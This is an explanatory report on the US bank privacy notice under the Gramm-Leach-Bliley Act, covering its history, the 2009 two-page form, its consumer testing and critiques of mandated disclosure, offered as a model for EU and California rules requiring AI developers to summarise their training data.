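# The two-page US bank privacy notice as a pattern for disclosing AI training data

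## The bank notice and the demand for training-data disclosure

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) requires US banks and other financial firms to explain to their customers, in writing, how they share customers' personal information. Since the end of 2009, firms have been able to meet this requirement with a standard two-page form (the bank form), which regulators designed and tested on consumers. AI developers, meaning the companies and other bodies that build AI models and offer them to others, have recently come under a similar requirement. The European Union since 2025 and California since 2026 have required them to publish a description of their training data, which is the text, images, sound, video and other material they use to build a model. Both requirements make firms describe something that outsiders cannot see for themselves. US bank regulators have a quarter of a century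 of experience with this kind of disclosure, and the first years went badly.

### Why Congress required a notice

Privacy was a late addition to GLBA. Since the 1930s US law had kept ordinary banks apart from securities firms, and later laws kept them out of most insurance business too. The main purpose of the 1999 Act was to remove those barriers, so that one holding company could own a bank, an insurer and a brokerage. In *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, describes the resulting worry that a merger would let one owner combine and sell a customer's health and mortgage records, which different companies had held until then.

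That worry alone did not get privacy into the bill. Peter Swire, a law professor who was the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy at the time, describes what happened in an article attached to his letter to regulators, Swire (2004), *Comment on Interagency Proposal to Consider Alternative Forms of Privacy Notices*. Financial reform nearly passed in 1998 with no noticeable privacy provisions, and in March 1999 the banking committees of both houses approved new bills with no significant ones. Then, on 9 June, Minnesota's attorney general sued U.S. Bank for selling customer records, including Social Security numbers and account numbers, to a telemarketing company called MemberWorks. MemberWorks phoned customers to offer dental and health plans, sent a postcard to anyone who sounded interested, and took money directly from their bank accounts unless they cancelled within thirty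 days. U.S. Bank's privacy policy had promised to strive for confidentiality and gave no hint of these practices. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Bancorp Settles With 38 States on Consumer Privacy* reports that MemberWorks paid the bank's parent company $4 million plus commissions for data on 900,000 customers.

The next day a House committee took up an amendment that gave customers an opt-out, meaning a bank could share their information unless they told it not to. One conservative member complained that he had received a Victoria's Secret catalogue at his Washington apartment, and he blamed his credit card company. The amendment passed on a voice vote, which shocked the industry's lobbyists.

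The final law was weaker. The committee's opt-out had covered sharing with both affiliates (companies under common ownership with the bank) and nonaffiliates (companies that are not). GLBA, which President Clinton signed on 12 November 1999, let customers opt out only of sharing with nonaffiliates, with some exceptions, and required only a notice for sharing with affiliates. So from the beginning, the notice announced a choice about some kinds of sharing, and for others it was a substitute for a choice that Congress had declined to grant. A training-data summary raises the same issue, since a company can describe a practice without giving anybody the power to stop it.

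Voluntary disclosure by banks had a poor record. Swire cites a 1998 survey by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which found that only 16 percent of financial websites had any statement about their information practices.

### The first notices

The rules that followed required firms to give each customer a privacy notice at the start of the relationship and every year after that. They covered far more than banks, because the legal definition of a financial institution includes many travel agencies and shops that sell on credit. The rules specified what a notice had to contain and required it to be "clear and conspicuous", but they did not prescribe a layout or standard wording. The first notices were due by 1 July 2001. Estimates of the number of notices mailed that year range from one billion to 2.5 billion.

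Mark Hochhauser, a readability consultant, collected 60 privacy notices and ran them through several programs that score prose by measures such as sentence length and word rarity. Hochhauser (2001) reports in *Lost in the Fine Print* that the average notice required a third- or fourth-year college reading level (grade 15.6), while literacy experts recommend a junior high school level for material meant for the general public. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where 100 is easiest and 60 is the usual target, the notices scored from 24 to 47 and averaged 34. Just ten would have met the minimum of 40 that several US states set for insurance policies. Only one notice had the word "rights" in its title.

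Software of this kind measures sentences and can't show what readers learned, so a short, plain-looking sentence can score well and still inform nobody. Hochhauser's example is the stock line "We maintain physical, electronic and procedural safeguards to protect customer information", which doesn't tell customers what the bank does. His figures are good evidence that the notices were hard to read, but weaker evidence of how much shorter words would have improved any particular notice.

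The regulators shared the blame with the banks' lawyers. They had published sample clauses that firms could copy, and one of these told customers, in a single sentence, that if they preferred that the bank not disclose their information they could opt out of the disclosures, that is, direct the bank not to make them. Hochhauser found that sentence word for word in one of his 60 notices. For most firms the clauses carried a safe harbor, meaning that regulators would treat a firm that used the approved wording correctly as having met its legal duty. Banks therefore had a reason to copy the official wording even when they could have written something clearer.

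Customers also found it hard to compare banks, even those with identical practices, because each firm designed its own notice, as the regulators later conceded in the Federal Register (2009). Some firms buried the notice in long terms and conditions. Others opened with statements about how much they valued privacy, which drew attention away from their data sharing. In July 2001 EPIC, Public Citizen and other groups petitioned the regulators for standard notices that people could understand.

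Few customers opted out. An unofficial industry figure put the share at five percent, and some estimates were below one percent. Bankers concluded that customers did not care, while privacy advocates concluded that customers could not understand the notices. The low rate is consistent with both explanations.

Swire nonetheless defended the notices, mainly for their effect on banks. To write a detailed notice, he argued, a bank had to find out where its data went, often for the first time, and some banks disliked what they found. His public example is Bank of America, which decided to stop sharing customer data with third parties. He also credited the law with helping to spread the job of chief privacy officer. Most of this rests on his conversations with people in the industry, and he had worked on the law himself, so he is not a neutral source. The mechanism is still plausible. Writing a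 long notice makes a firm examine its own practices and gives regulators something to hold it to, but most customers will read only a short one, so Swire recommended having both.

### The notice is compulsory and the form is not

In 2006 Congress told the regulators to design a standard form. It had to be comprehensible, succinct and clearly laid out, and let consumers see what information a firm shares and compare firms. Eight agencies issued the form in 2009.

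The law requires banks to give a privacy notice, but Congress made this form optional, and a bank may still write its own notice if the text complies with the rules. Banks have an incentive to use the form because it carries a safe harbor, which replaced the one attached to the old sample clauses. A bank that fills in the form correctly has met its disclosure duty, while a bank that writes its own text risks a regulator finding it unclear. This incentive had to outweigh objections raised during the drafting, when many firms said the form was too simple to describe what they did and one commenter feared that it would increase opt-outs.

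### What developers train models on, and who wants to know

A language model is a very large set of numbers that do nothing useful at first. Developers run text through the model piece by piece, adjusting the numbers each time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This first stage, called pre-training, uses the largest collections of data, including books, computer code and, above all, web crawls, which are web pages copied in bulk by automated programs. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, developers tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. Developers may also use their own customers' chats or synthetic data, which is material written by another AI model.

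The answer to "what did they train it on?" depends on the stage of training. A novel most likely entered during pre-training, while a customer's conversation with a chatbot was more likely used for tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to cover every stage. Its compulsory part excludes documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

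The Commission's notice is also the fullest official statement of who the information is for. Authors and other rightsholders (people or firms that own copyright or a similar right in the material) come first, because they cannot enforce their rights against a use they cannot detect. People whose personal data a crawler picked up face the same difficulty in enforcing their rights under EU data protection law. A summary that puts scraped data and chat data side by side could help them and the authorities that enforce those rights. Businesses that build a model into their own products want to know how varied the training material was, since a model trained on little Portuguese may serve Portuguese customers badly. Researchers want to judge a model's limits and the harms that its data might cause. The Commission adds that, for the sake of competition, users and companies should be able to learn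 whether a developer trained on their data or on the output of their models.

According to the official bill analysis, quoted in the law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the aim of California's bill was to let consumers compare competing AI systems and decide how much to trust them.

The novelist wants to know about one book. The business buyer wants proportions and can do without titles, and a data protection authority wants to know where personal data came from and on what legal basis the developer took it. Banks have an easier task because they write only to customers, about those customers' own records, and know their addresses. Many of the people with a stake in training data have never dealt with the developer, and they will see a summary on a website only if they look for it.

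Two laws now require publication:

- Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products, to publish a summary of their training content on a template that the Commission supplies (the EU summary).
- Since 1 January 2026 California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, has required developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images and the like, to post documentation about their training data on their own websites (the California notice).

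### The five working parts of a notice

A disclosure rule of this kind has five working parts, and the banks' experience shows what each is for.

- Fixed questions. If every firm answers the same questions in the same order, a reader can find the answer and notice when one is missing. In 2001 there were required topics without fixed questions, and firms wrote around them.
- A reader who understands the answers. Hochhauser's scores are about this part. For training data one must first settle which reader.
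- Comparison across firms. This needs the first two parts, and it also needs firms similar enough for the same answer to mean the same thing.
- Something the reader can do. A bank customer can opt out of some sharing, or take the account elsewhere. An author who learns that a developer used her book after the model is finished is in a different position, because the use she might have refused has already happened.
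- Someone who checks. GLBA gives customers no right of their own to sue, so accuracy depends on regulators. Banks already had examiners who inspected their internal systems before the Act, and those examiners could add privacy to the list. For AI the corresponding body in Europe is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

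Some of these five parts may not apply to AI developers as they do to banks, but a notice can do some good with several of them missing. The self-inspection that Swire described requires questions detailed enough to make a firm search its own records, and a checker whom the firm takes seriously. It would work even if no member of the public read the result. Helping a customer choose between two banks, or a company between two AI models, is harder because both notices must answer the same questions, the answers must be true, and the reader must understand them.

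## How the two-page bank form works

Regulators wrote most of the text on the bank form, so it is the same at every bank. The bank adds its name, chooses some terms from official lists and answers a fixed set of questions about its sharing. Since 2011 the form has been part of Regulation P, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Other agencies have parallel rules for firms such as stockbrokers. The official instructions, in the CFPB's *Appendix to Part 1016*, cover even the type size and paper color.

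### The top of page one

The title is a question: what does this bank do with your personal information? One commenter wanted to call the document a privacy notice instead. According to the Federal Register, the regulators refused because their research had found that consumers took those words to mean that the bank didn't share anything, and so were less likely to read on. The bank prints the month and year when it last revised the notice in the corner above the title. An advocacy group asked for an extra column showing what changed, but the regulators required only the date.

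Three boxes follow. The "Why?" box tells consumers, in the same words at every bank, that federal law lets them limit some but not all sharing and requires the bank to explain its practices.

The "What?" box lists kinds of information that the bank collects and shares. Every bank must list Social Security numbers first, then exactly five terms from a menu of 23 that includes income, credit scores and overdraft history. A bank that collects twelve kinds of information still lists six, so the box gives examples rather than a complete list. A standard sentence says that the sharing continues after a customer leaves. Some firms objected to that sentence in principle, though none claimed to treat former customers differently.

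The "How?" box introduces the table below it, which the regulators considered the heart of the form.

### The seven reasons for sharing

The left column of the table lists seven reasons a financial firm may share customers' information. The middle column is headed "Does [bank's name] share?", and the bank must answer yes or no. The right column is headed "Can you limit this sharing?" The bank writes "Yes" if it offers an opt-out, "No" if it doesn't, and "We don't share" if it answered no in the middle column.

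| Reason on the form | What it covers | Does the law require an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| For our everyday business purposes | Processing payments, running accounts, answering court orders, reporting to credit bureaus | No |
| For our marketing purposes | Giving data to contractors, such as a mailing firm, that promote the bank's own products | No |
| For joint marketing with other financial companies | Offers that the bank and another financial firm make together under a written contract | No |
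| For our affiliates' everyday business purposes: transactions and experiences | The bank's own records of its dealings with the customer, such as payment history | No |
| For our affiliates' everyday business purposes: creditworthiness | Other information, such as what the bank learned from a credit report | **Yes** |
| For our affiliates to market to you | Affiliates using the bank's data to sell their own products | **Yes** |
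| For nonaffiliates to market to you | Outside companies using the bank's data to sell their own products | **Yes** |

GLBA gives customers the right to opt out only of sharing with nonaffiliates. The form's two opt-outs concerning affiliates come from an older law on credit records, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Customers don't need to know this, since the form lists the opt-outs from both laws in one table.

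Banks may also offer opt-outs that the law does not require. A bank that lets customers refuse joint marketing, for example, writes "Yes" in the right column of that row.

Many firms asked to list only the kinds of sharing they engaged in. The regulators kept all seven rows, including those where a bank would answer "No" in the middle column, because they wanted customers to be able to compare a bank's practices with everything that financial firms may legally do. A bank may leave out only the row on affiliates' marketing if, for instance, it has no affiliates or sends a separate notice about them.

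Firms also complained that a yes or a no could not capture practices that differed from one product to another. The regulators answered that such a bank could either make its practices uniform and issue one notice, or issue separate notices. A bank that doesn't share data now but wants to keep the right to do so must answer yes. The middle column therefore lists the sharing a bank allows itself, whether or not it currently shares any data.

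### The opt-out box and the second page

A bank that offers an opt-out includes a box headed "To limit our sharing" below the table. The box lists the ways to opt out, which the bank chooses from telephone, a website and a mail-in slip at the foot of the page. The opt-out choices must match the "Yes" answers in the table's right column. The bank must wait at least 30 days after sending a new customer the notice before sharing that customer's information. A smaller box gives a telephone number or web address for questions.

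Customers can opt out at any time. Under *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (eCFR, 2011), an opt-out from sharing with nonaffiliates lasts until the customer revokes it, and it still protects the old records after the account closes. The rule also lets a bank offer a partial opt-out that covers only some information or some recipients. The form leaves out this option because the regulators found that few banks offered it and thought it would confuse people.

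The second page starts with questions and answers, and a bank writes very little of this itself. For example, it must use a standard reply to explain how it protects information, and may add no more than 30 words. The standard reply refers to security measures that comply with federal law, a phrase close to one of the old sample clauses, so some of the stock language that Hochhauser criticized survived the redesign.

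The form then defines affiliates, nonaffiliates and joint marketing. The bank adds its own details in italics under each standard definition. It gives examples of affiliated companies, but needs to give only categories of nonaffiliates and joint marketing partners, such as "mortgage companies". A customer can therefore learn from the form that a bank shares data with outside insurers, but not which ones.

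Banks may use the optional last box, "Other important information", only to include a slip that the customer signs to confirm receipt, which a car dealers' association had requested, or to explain state or foreign privacy law. Vermont, for instance, requires a customer's consent before a bank shares creditworthiness information with affiliates. A bank that operates in several states can answer "Yes" for everyone in the row for this sharing and explain the Vermont rule in the box, or it can print a separate Vermont notice that answers "No".

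### What the safe harbor covers

The safe harbor covers the content of the privacy and opt-out notices, and of the notices about affiliates that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. To keep it, the bank must not change the form's wording, order or layout. It may add its logo, use some color and translate the form into other languages, and a credit union may write "member" in place of "customer". It may not add slogans, pictures or a paragraph about the benefits of sharing, which several firms had wanted. The form may sit inside a longer brochure as long as it stays intact and easy to notice.

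The type must be at least 10 points and the page must be in portrait orientation. Regulators set these rules after eight years of reading notices in tiny type on folded leaflets.

Under the safe harbor, regulators take responsibility for the clarity of the standard text, but each bank remains responsible for the truth of its own answers. The official form is no defense for a bank that says it doesn't share with nonaffiliates and then sells them a customer list, or for one that ignores opt-out requests. This suits a cautious legal department, because a bank can check its own sharing more easily than it can predict whether a regulator will think the bank's own wording is clear.

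### How the form reaches the customer

Regulation P requires banks to deliver the notice so that they can reasonably expect each customer to receive it. A bank can hand over a printed copy, mail it to the customer's last known address, or, for accounts opened online, show it on a website and require the customer to acknowledge it before opening the account. A sign in the branch or an explanation over the telephone is not enough.

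A bank normally gives a customer the first notice by the time the relationship begins, and must then send one every year unless an exception applies. Congress created the exception in a December 2015 highway-funding law, and the CFPB added it to Regulation P in 2018. A bank can now skip the yearly notice if it shares customer information with nonaffiliates only in ways that do not trigger the GLBA opt-out and has not changed its relevant practices since its last notice.

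The exception spared customers a lot of repetitive mail. But its conditions don't cover most sharing with affiliates, so a bank can share widely within its own group, owe customers an opt-out for some of that sharing, and still send them the form only once. Someone who opened an account ten years ago may have an opt-out they last saw on a form they have since thrown away.

Customers have stronger protection when a bank wants to start selling their data to outsiders. Before the bank shares information with a new category of unaffiliated company, if the sharing triggers the right to opt out, it must send customers a revised notice and give them time to opt out. It must then resume sending yearly notices.

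### A worked example

Alder Bank, a fictional bank, belongs to the same corporate group as Alder Insurance. The bank gives the insurer its customers' account records and lets it use them to decide whom to approach about home insurance. The bank also has a contract with Finch Cards, an unrelated company, to offer a credit card under both names. A mailing firm sends the bank's own advertisements. The bank doesn't give credit reports to Alder Insurance or sell customer lists.

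| Reason | Does Alder Bank share? | Can you limit this sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| For our everyday business purposes | Yes | No |
| For our marketing purposes | Yes | No |
| For joint marketing with other financial companies | Yes | No |
| For our affiliates' everyday business purposes: transactions and experiences | Yes | No |
| For our affiliates' everyday business purposes: creditworthiness | No | We don't share |
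| For our affiliates to market to you | Yes | Yes |
| For nonaffiliates to market to you | No | We don't share |

A customer who calls the opt-out number can stop Alder Insurance from using the bank's data to sell her a policy. She cannot stop the bank from sending the insurer her payment history, because Alder Bank offers no opt-out from sharing for affiliates' everyday business purposes. The regulators admitted that the opt-out for affiliates' marketing, which restricts how affiliates use the data but not whether they receive it, was very hard to explain both simply and exactly.

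She can't stop the card offers either. Finch Cards is a nonaffiliate and receives her data for marketing, yet Alder Bank correctly answers that it doesn't share her data for nonaffiliates to market to her. Regulation P treats joint marketing separately and requires no opt-out if a written contract commits the two firms to offer, endorse or sponsor a financial product together and forbids the partner to use the data for anything else. If Alder Bank sold its list to Finch Cards so that Finch could advertise its own card, the bank would have to answer "Yes" in both columns of the nonaffiliates row, and she could refuse. The same data would go to the same company in both cases. A customer who read only the nonaffiliates row would get the wrong impression of who receives her information, although every answer on the form is true.

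On page two, the bank could name Alder Insurance among its affiliates, while Finch Cards would appear only as "credit card companies". The bank shares data with outsiders only under exceptions to the GLBA opt-out, so it doesn't have to send the form again unless its practices change.

With narrow exceptions, Regulation P forbids a bank to give nonaffiliates account numbers for telemarketing or direct mail. This blocks the method MemberWorks used to charge U.S. Bank's customers. The table needs no row for this protection because the customer has nothing to read or decide.

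### Proposals to change the form

The 2009 design is still in use. The main proposal to change it is the *GUARD Financial Data Act*, which four Republican members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced on 21 April 2026. It would add several items to the notice, including why a bank collects information, how long it keeps it, whether the data goes to countries such as China or Russia, and how the bank uses artificial intelligence to process it. Regulators would have to update the form to match, and banks using the old form would keep their safe harbor for two years after the update. The bill would also require banks to get consent before collecting certain sensitive information, such as a health diagnosis or precise location, whereas the present form mainly covers opt-outs.

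The bill would override state privacy laws for financial firms. States may now set stricter rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026) notes, so Vermont's rule on consent would presumably no longer apply. A bill in the previous Congress that would also have overridden state law passed committee but never became law.

Consumer groups oppose the new bill. On the day it was introduced, 45 organizations sent Congress a letter, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to the Discussion Draft Amending the Gramm-Leach-Bliley-Act* (2026), which criticized an earlier draft and pointed out how much data now moves within merged financial firms. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, objects that the draft would expand an ineffective system of notice and choice that leaves consumers, rather than banks, to protect privacy. That objection also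 applies to the current form. In August, PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026) described the rewrite as still under consideration, and there was no sign of a vote by early December.

### What makes a fixed form possible

The regulators could reduce bank privacy to seven rows because the law had already defined the terms. The law covers information that a customer gives the bank to get a financial service, that results from their transactions, or that the bank otherwise obtains in serving them, including the fact that they are a customer. It generally excludes lawfully public information, such as a listed telephone number. A similar rule for AI developers would exclude much of a web crawl. The law also divides recipients into affiliates and nonaffiliates based on control, which a 25 percent stake in a company's voting shares is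 enough to establish. Each of the seven reasons corresponds to particular legal provisions, which the regulators only had to put into plain words.

The GUARD bill would require banks to disclose the "categories of practices" in their use of AI, but it doesn't list any categories. Regulators would have to define them before a bank could answer yes or no. If regulators left the categories to the banks, each bank would describe its AI in its own way, as banks described their data sharing in 2001.

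The form also depends on the bank knowing who the reader is, because it has to match each opt-out to a particular customer's records. The regulators suggested printing a random code on each notice so that customers could opt out without giving their Social Security numbers.

Finally, every row is about the bank's own conduct, so its staff can answer from its contracts and internal policies. They don't have to say how much data the bank shares or trace where each item came from. If the bank buys information from a credit bureau, one standard sentence on page two covers it.

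## What readers understood when the form was tested

In September 2004 six regulators hired an information-design firm, Kleimann Communication Group, to find out why people neither read nor understood privacy notices, and to draft a better one. According to the firm's report, *Evolution of a Prototype Financial Privacy Notice* (2006), it tested drafts on 66 people over twelve months, revising them as it went. Two focus groups in Baltimore discussed early designs. Seven people in Washington commented on particular words and headings, and four more took part in a trial run. Then 35 people in five cities each worked through a draft while an interviewer noted where they went wrong.

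Most test participants did not understand how banks share information. Details about one bank's sharing meant almost nothing to them because they didn't know what other banks might do. The form therefore has a general explanation of sharing before the table, and the table covers more than the bank's own practices. Kleimann also tested a prose version of the same facts, which people found harder to use.

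Interviews like these are good for finding out how readers misunderstand a notice, but too few people saw each draft to estimate how common the mistakes would be.

### The rule against steering the reader

The designers had to inform customers without pushing them toward any decision. They avoided provocative words, even to attract attention, and in every round of testing they listened for comments suggesting the draft was biased. This requirement suits a law that leaves the choice to the customer, and it probably made the form easier for banks to accept.

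The uniform layout also makes a row showing that a bank sells customer lists to outsiders look just like the row on processing payments. *Bolder is Better*, a paper on concise online privacy notices, discusses highlighting whatever is unexpected or risky instead, which it says would serve users and regulators but not necessarily companies. At a 2016 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop, whose slides appear in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), one speaker advised designers to signal new information and make a disclosure feel unfamiliar.

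A standard form makes each notice look like the last one. Kleimann counted this as an advantage, since people who know the form know where to look for differences. That helps someone comparing two banks, but someone sorting the mail may recognize the form and throw it away.

### The survey in the shopping malls

In March and April 2008 the research company Macro International interviewed 1,032 adults in shopping malls in five US cities. Levy and Hastak (2008) analyzed the results for the regulators in *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*. Alan Levy was a Food and Drug Administration scientist who had worked on the Nutrition Facts panel on American food packages, and Manoj Hastak was a marketing professor.

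The survey compared four styles of notice: Kleimann's table, a version that replaced the table with a bulleted list, a typical notice of the time, and a notice made only of the regulators' old sample clauses. Each style had a version for each of three fictional banks. Mars Bank shared the least and offered no opt-outs, Neptune Bank shared the most and offered the most opt-outs, and Mercury Bank fell in between. Even if a customer used every opt-out, Neptune still shared more than Mercury, and Mercury more than Mars.

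Macro assigned each person one style at random. The interviewer handed over the notices of two banks, asked the person to read them, and asked which bank they would choose if products and interest rates were identical, and why. The interviewer also asked four factual questions. The interviewer then swapped one notice for the third bank's and repeated the questions. People kept the notices in front of them throughout, and the interview took 15 to 20 minutes.

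For the factual questions, Levy and Hastak gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and 0 for "don't know". They added the points from the two rounds, so a score could range from −2 to 2.

| Measure | Table | Bulleted list | Typical notice | Sample clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the bank that shared less and gave a true reason about sharing (first pair) | **40.6%** | 21.1% | 12.0% | 25.9% |
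| Which bank shares more? | **1.0** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Which bank collects more? | **1.1** | **1.1** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Which bank lets you opt out? | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | **0.9** |
| Which bank shares more once you have opted out of everything? | **−0.1** | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Found the ways to contact the bank (average for telephone and website) | 58.2% | 59.4% | 63.4% | **76.3%** |

The first row is the best evidence for the form. Four in ten people who saw the table chose the bank that shared less and could correctly explain why, compared with about one in eight of those who saw a typical notice. The gap was almost the same for the second pair of banks, 37.0 percent against 10.9 percent. The bulleted list contained the same information as the table but did only about half as well on the first pair, so much of the gain came from the layout. Nearly 30 percent of people who saw the typical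 notice justified their first choice with something that wasn't in the notice, such as a lower interest rate.

People with the table did better than chance on the hardest question, which was about sharing after opting out. Their score of −0.1 means they gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, but the question had three possible answers (one bank, the other, or both equally), and random guessing would average about −0.7. People with the list or the sample clauses did little better than guessing, and people with the typical notice did worse.

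### Where the table lost

People who saw the table notice did badly when asked which bank offered an opt-out, often naming Mars, which offered none. Levy and Hastak attribute this to the question's wording, which asked which bank gave an "opportunity to limit or to opt out" of sharing. Someone choosing a bank could reasonably think that picking Mars was a way to limit sharing. The table and list notices never used the word "opt-out" in their main text, so their readers had nothing to correct that impression. The regulators adopted this explanation and called both readings of the question accurate.

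Some evidence supports this explanation. When people explained their choice of bank, those with the table or the list were almost three times as likely as the others to say that a low-sharing bank offered opt-outs it didn't have. But Levy and Hastak arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, and it isn't a full defense of the form. Customers need to know whether they have an opt-out before they can use it, and the old sample clauses conveyed this better in the survey.

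The sample-clause notices also worked best when people had to find out how to contact the bank, probably because they were shorter. They had 5 to 10 inches of text, compared with 15 to 20 for the table notices. A short notice is easier to scan for a single fact, but the added context in a longer one is more useful for deciding between two banks.

Some people chose the bank that shared more and said they did so because it offered more opt-outs. Later in the interview, only 17 percent of this group said they liked banks sharing their data with nonaffiliates, compared with 32 percent of people who chose the higher-sharing bank for other reasons and 20 percent of those who chose the lower-sharing bank. Levy and Hastak concluded that the first group had probably assumed that a bank with more opt-outs shared less. In this survey, the bank with more opt-outs always shared more, because a bank that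 shares little has little for customers to opt out of.

People also couldn't judge how well a notice had informed them. All four styles got similar ratings for clarity and ease of use, although the test scores were far apart. Each person saw only one style and had nothing to compare it with, but the result suggests that asking readers whether a disclosure was clear is a poor way to test it.

Industry critics objected that the sample came from malls, excluded people who were not fluent in English, and saw notices only from banks. They added that accuracy was low even with the table. According to the Federal Register, the regulators conceded that most consumers probably have a limited understanding of information sharing after a brief look at any style of notice, but replied that the table was still the best of the four. Random assignment supports the regulators' ranking, but the critics have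 the better case on overall accuracy, since only four in ten people given the table both chose the bank that shared less and gave a correct reason.

### Seven more readers

Because of the weak results on opting out and industry complaints that three pages were too many, the regulators then cut the form to two pages and moved the opt-out instructions from the last page to the first. To check the changes, Kleimann Communication Group interviewed seven people in the Washington area over two weeks, for about 90 minutes each (*Financial Privacy Notice*, 2009).

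The main question was where to put the opt-out instructions. One version put the telephone number and web address inside the table, under each "Yes" in the right column. The other put them in a separate box below the table. Reactions were mixed in the first two rounds, but later participants preferred the box because it was easier to spot and left the table less cluttered. Some people skipped the sentence about sharing former customers' data when it was near the top of the page, so Kleimann moved it into the opt-out box on forms that have one.

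Testing with seven people can catch an obvious blunder, but it can't show whether the new box raised the score for finding the opt-out from 58 percent toward the sample clauses' 76 percent. The FTC's official chronology, *Financial Privacy Rule*, lists no further survey before the regulators issued the form in November 2009. The large survey therefore tested an earlier version, and the part of the form that did worst changed most afterward.

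### Reading a notice when it arrives

The people tested in malls read the notices because an interviewer asked them to. At home, people get a notice along with their bank statement and advertising, and nobody asks them to read it.

Industry polls from 2001 suggest that people read their privacy notices. In a Harris poll of 1,001 adults for a securities trade group, 67 percent of those who remembered getting a notice said they had read it, and 84 percent of those readers said they understood it (BenefitsPRO, *Consumers satisfied with privacy disclosures, SIA finds*, 2001). American Banker's *Opt-Out Notices Give No One a Thrill* reports that in a bankers' association's telephone poll, two out of three people who remembered getting a notice claimed to have read it.

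These figures are almost certainly too high. Both leave out people who threw the notice away without noticing it, and people tend to say they read more than they do, as a speaker at the FTC's 2016 workshop warned. The claim of 84 percent comprehension is also hard to reconcile with Hochhauser's finding that the notices were written at a college reading level, or with the mall survey, where people did poorly with the typical notice but rated it as highly as the others.

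Research on online terms and privacy policies gives much lower numbers. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company that tests policies on the public, cites estimates that from under 1 percent to roughly 20 percent of people open them. Most people have good reason not to. According to a 2008 study, reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits, once a month each, would take 244 hours a year. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, summarized the study in her 2013 slides, *Privacy Notice and Choice in Practice*.

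Making a form clearer does not necessarily get people to open it. *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a research review by the Behavioural Insights Team, separates techniques that get people to open a document from techniques that help them understand it. It lists standardized summary tables among the techniques for understanding. The techniques for getting attention include timely prompts, money, trusted messengers and appeals to urgency, most of which would be hard to fit into a neutral form from a bank.

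### Acting on it

The most detailed figures on opting out come from the *ACB Privacy Compliance Survey* (2001) by America's Community Bankers, a trade association of small banks. Of the 186 member institutions that responded, 43 offered customers an opt-out. At 25 of those 43, no more than about 1 percent of customers had used it. Another ten reported between 1 and 5 percent, and eight reported more.

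The association attributed the low opt-out rates to customers' trust in their banks. Privacy groups disagreed. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Get Noticed* describes inquiries from people who had clearly read their notices but were confused about the most basic parts of the law, and it attributes the low rates to ignorance of what banks did. Trust may have played a part, since the association found higher rates at big banks, but the groups it compared were small. All four institutions with more than $10 billion in assets that offered an opt-out reported rates above 1 percent, while all six with between $50 million and $100 million reported rates below half a percent.

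Silence is hard to read as approval. When the telephone company US West wrote to customers asking permission to use their calling records, only 6 to 11 percent of households agreed, according to the think tank NCPA. People who did nothing kept their data private by default. If silence showed a preference, then the 95 percent or more who ignored an opt-out were content to have their data shared, while the 90 percent or so who ignored US West objected. More likely, most people in both cases never dealt with the letter. The mall survey is also evidence against reading silence as approval, since people there on average disliked banks sharing their data with other companies, whichever notice they had seen.

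People who do notice a choice may be afraid to use it. In 2012 Cranor, Hastak and others showed 1,505 people the small icon that advertisers place on targeted ads, with various phrases beside it. Clicking the icon leads to an opt-out page. Depending on the phrase, 42 to 63 percent thought clicking would probably or definitely make more ads pop up.

All the opt-out rates above date from the time of the old prose notices or earlier, so they can't show whether the two-page form led more people to opt out.

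### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that one should expect results like these from any law of this type. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of three states and found several hundred that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, on subjects ranging from mortgage terms and surgical risks to car repairs and dog sales. They then reviewed the research on whether these disclosures work and concluded that they regularly fail.

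They explain that disclosure works only if every step in a long chain succeeds. Lawmakers must pick a problem that information can solve and specify the right information. Firms must interpret the rule properly and follow it. Readers must notice the disclosure, read it, understand it, and use it to choose better, all while facing many such documents at once. Their other argument is that disclosure does political harm, because it lets lawmakers seem to act while driving out better regulation. In a summary of the later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) goes further, saying that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

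Suppose that 20 percent of customers open a notice, which is the top of the range for online terms, and that they understand it as well as the shoppers in the malls did. With the typical notice, about 2 in 100 customers would then choose the more private bank for a sound reason. With the table, about 8 in 100 would, which is more than three times as many but still fewer than one in ten.

Ben-Shahar and his colleague Adam Chilton also tested simplification directly, in an experiment described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. They set up a sham online survey, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, and asked people intimate questions about risky sex. Beforehand, each person saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of a privacy disclosure. All six described the same alarming policy, which let the researchers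 sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. The versions differed in how closely the text followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples, active language and readable type.

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) reports that the version of the privacy policy people saw made little or no difference. Those who saw the clearest text understood their rights no better and were just as willing to reveal personal information. They were also pleased with the policy, as were people who had seen a blank screen.

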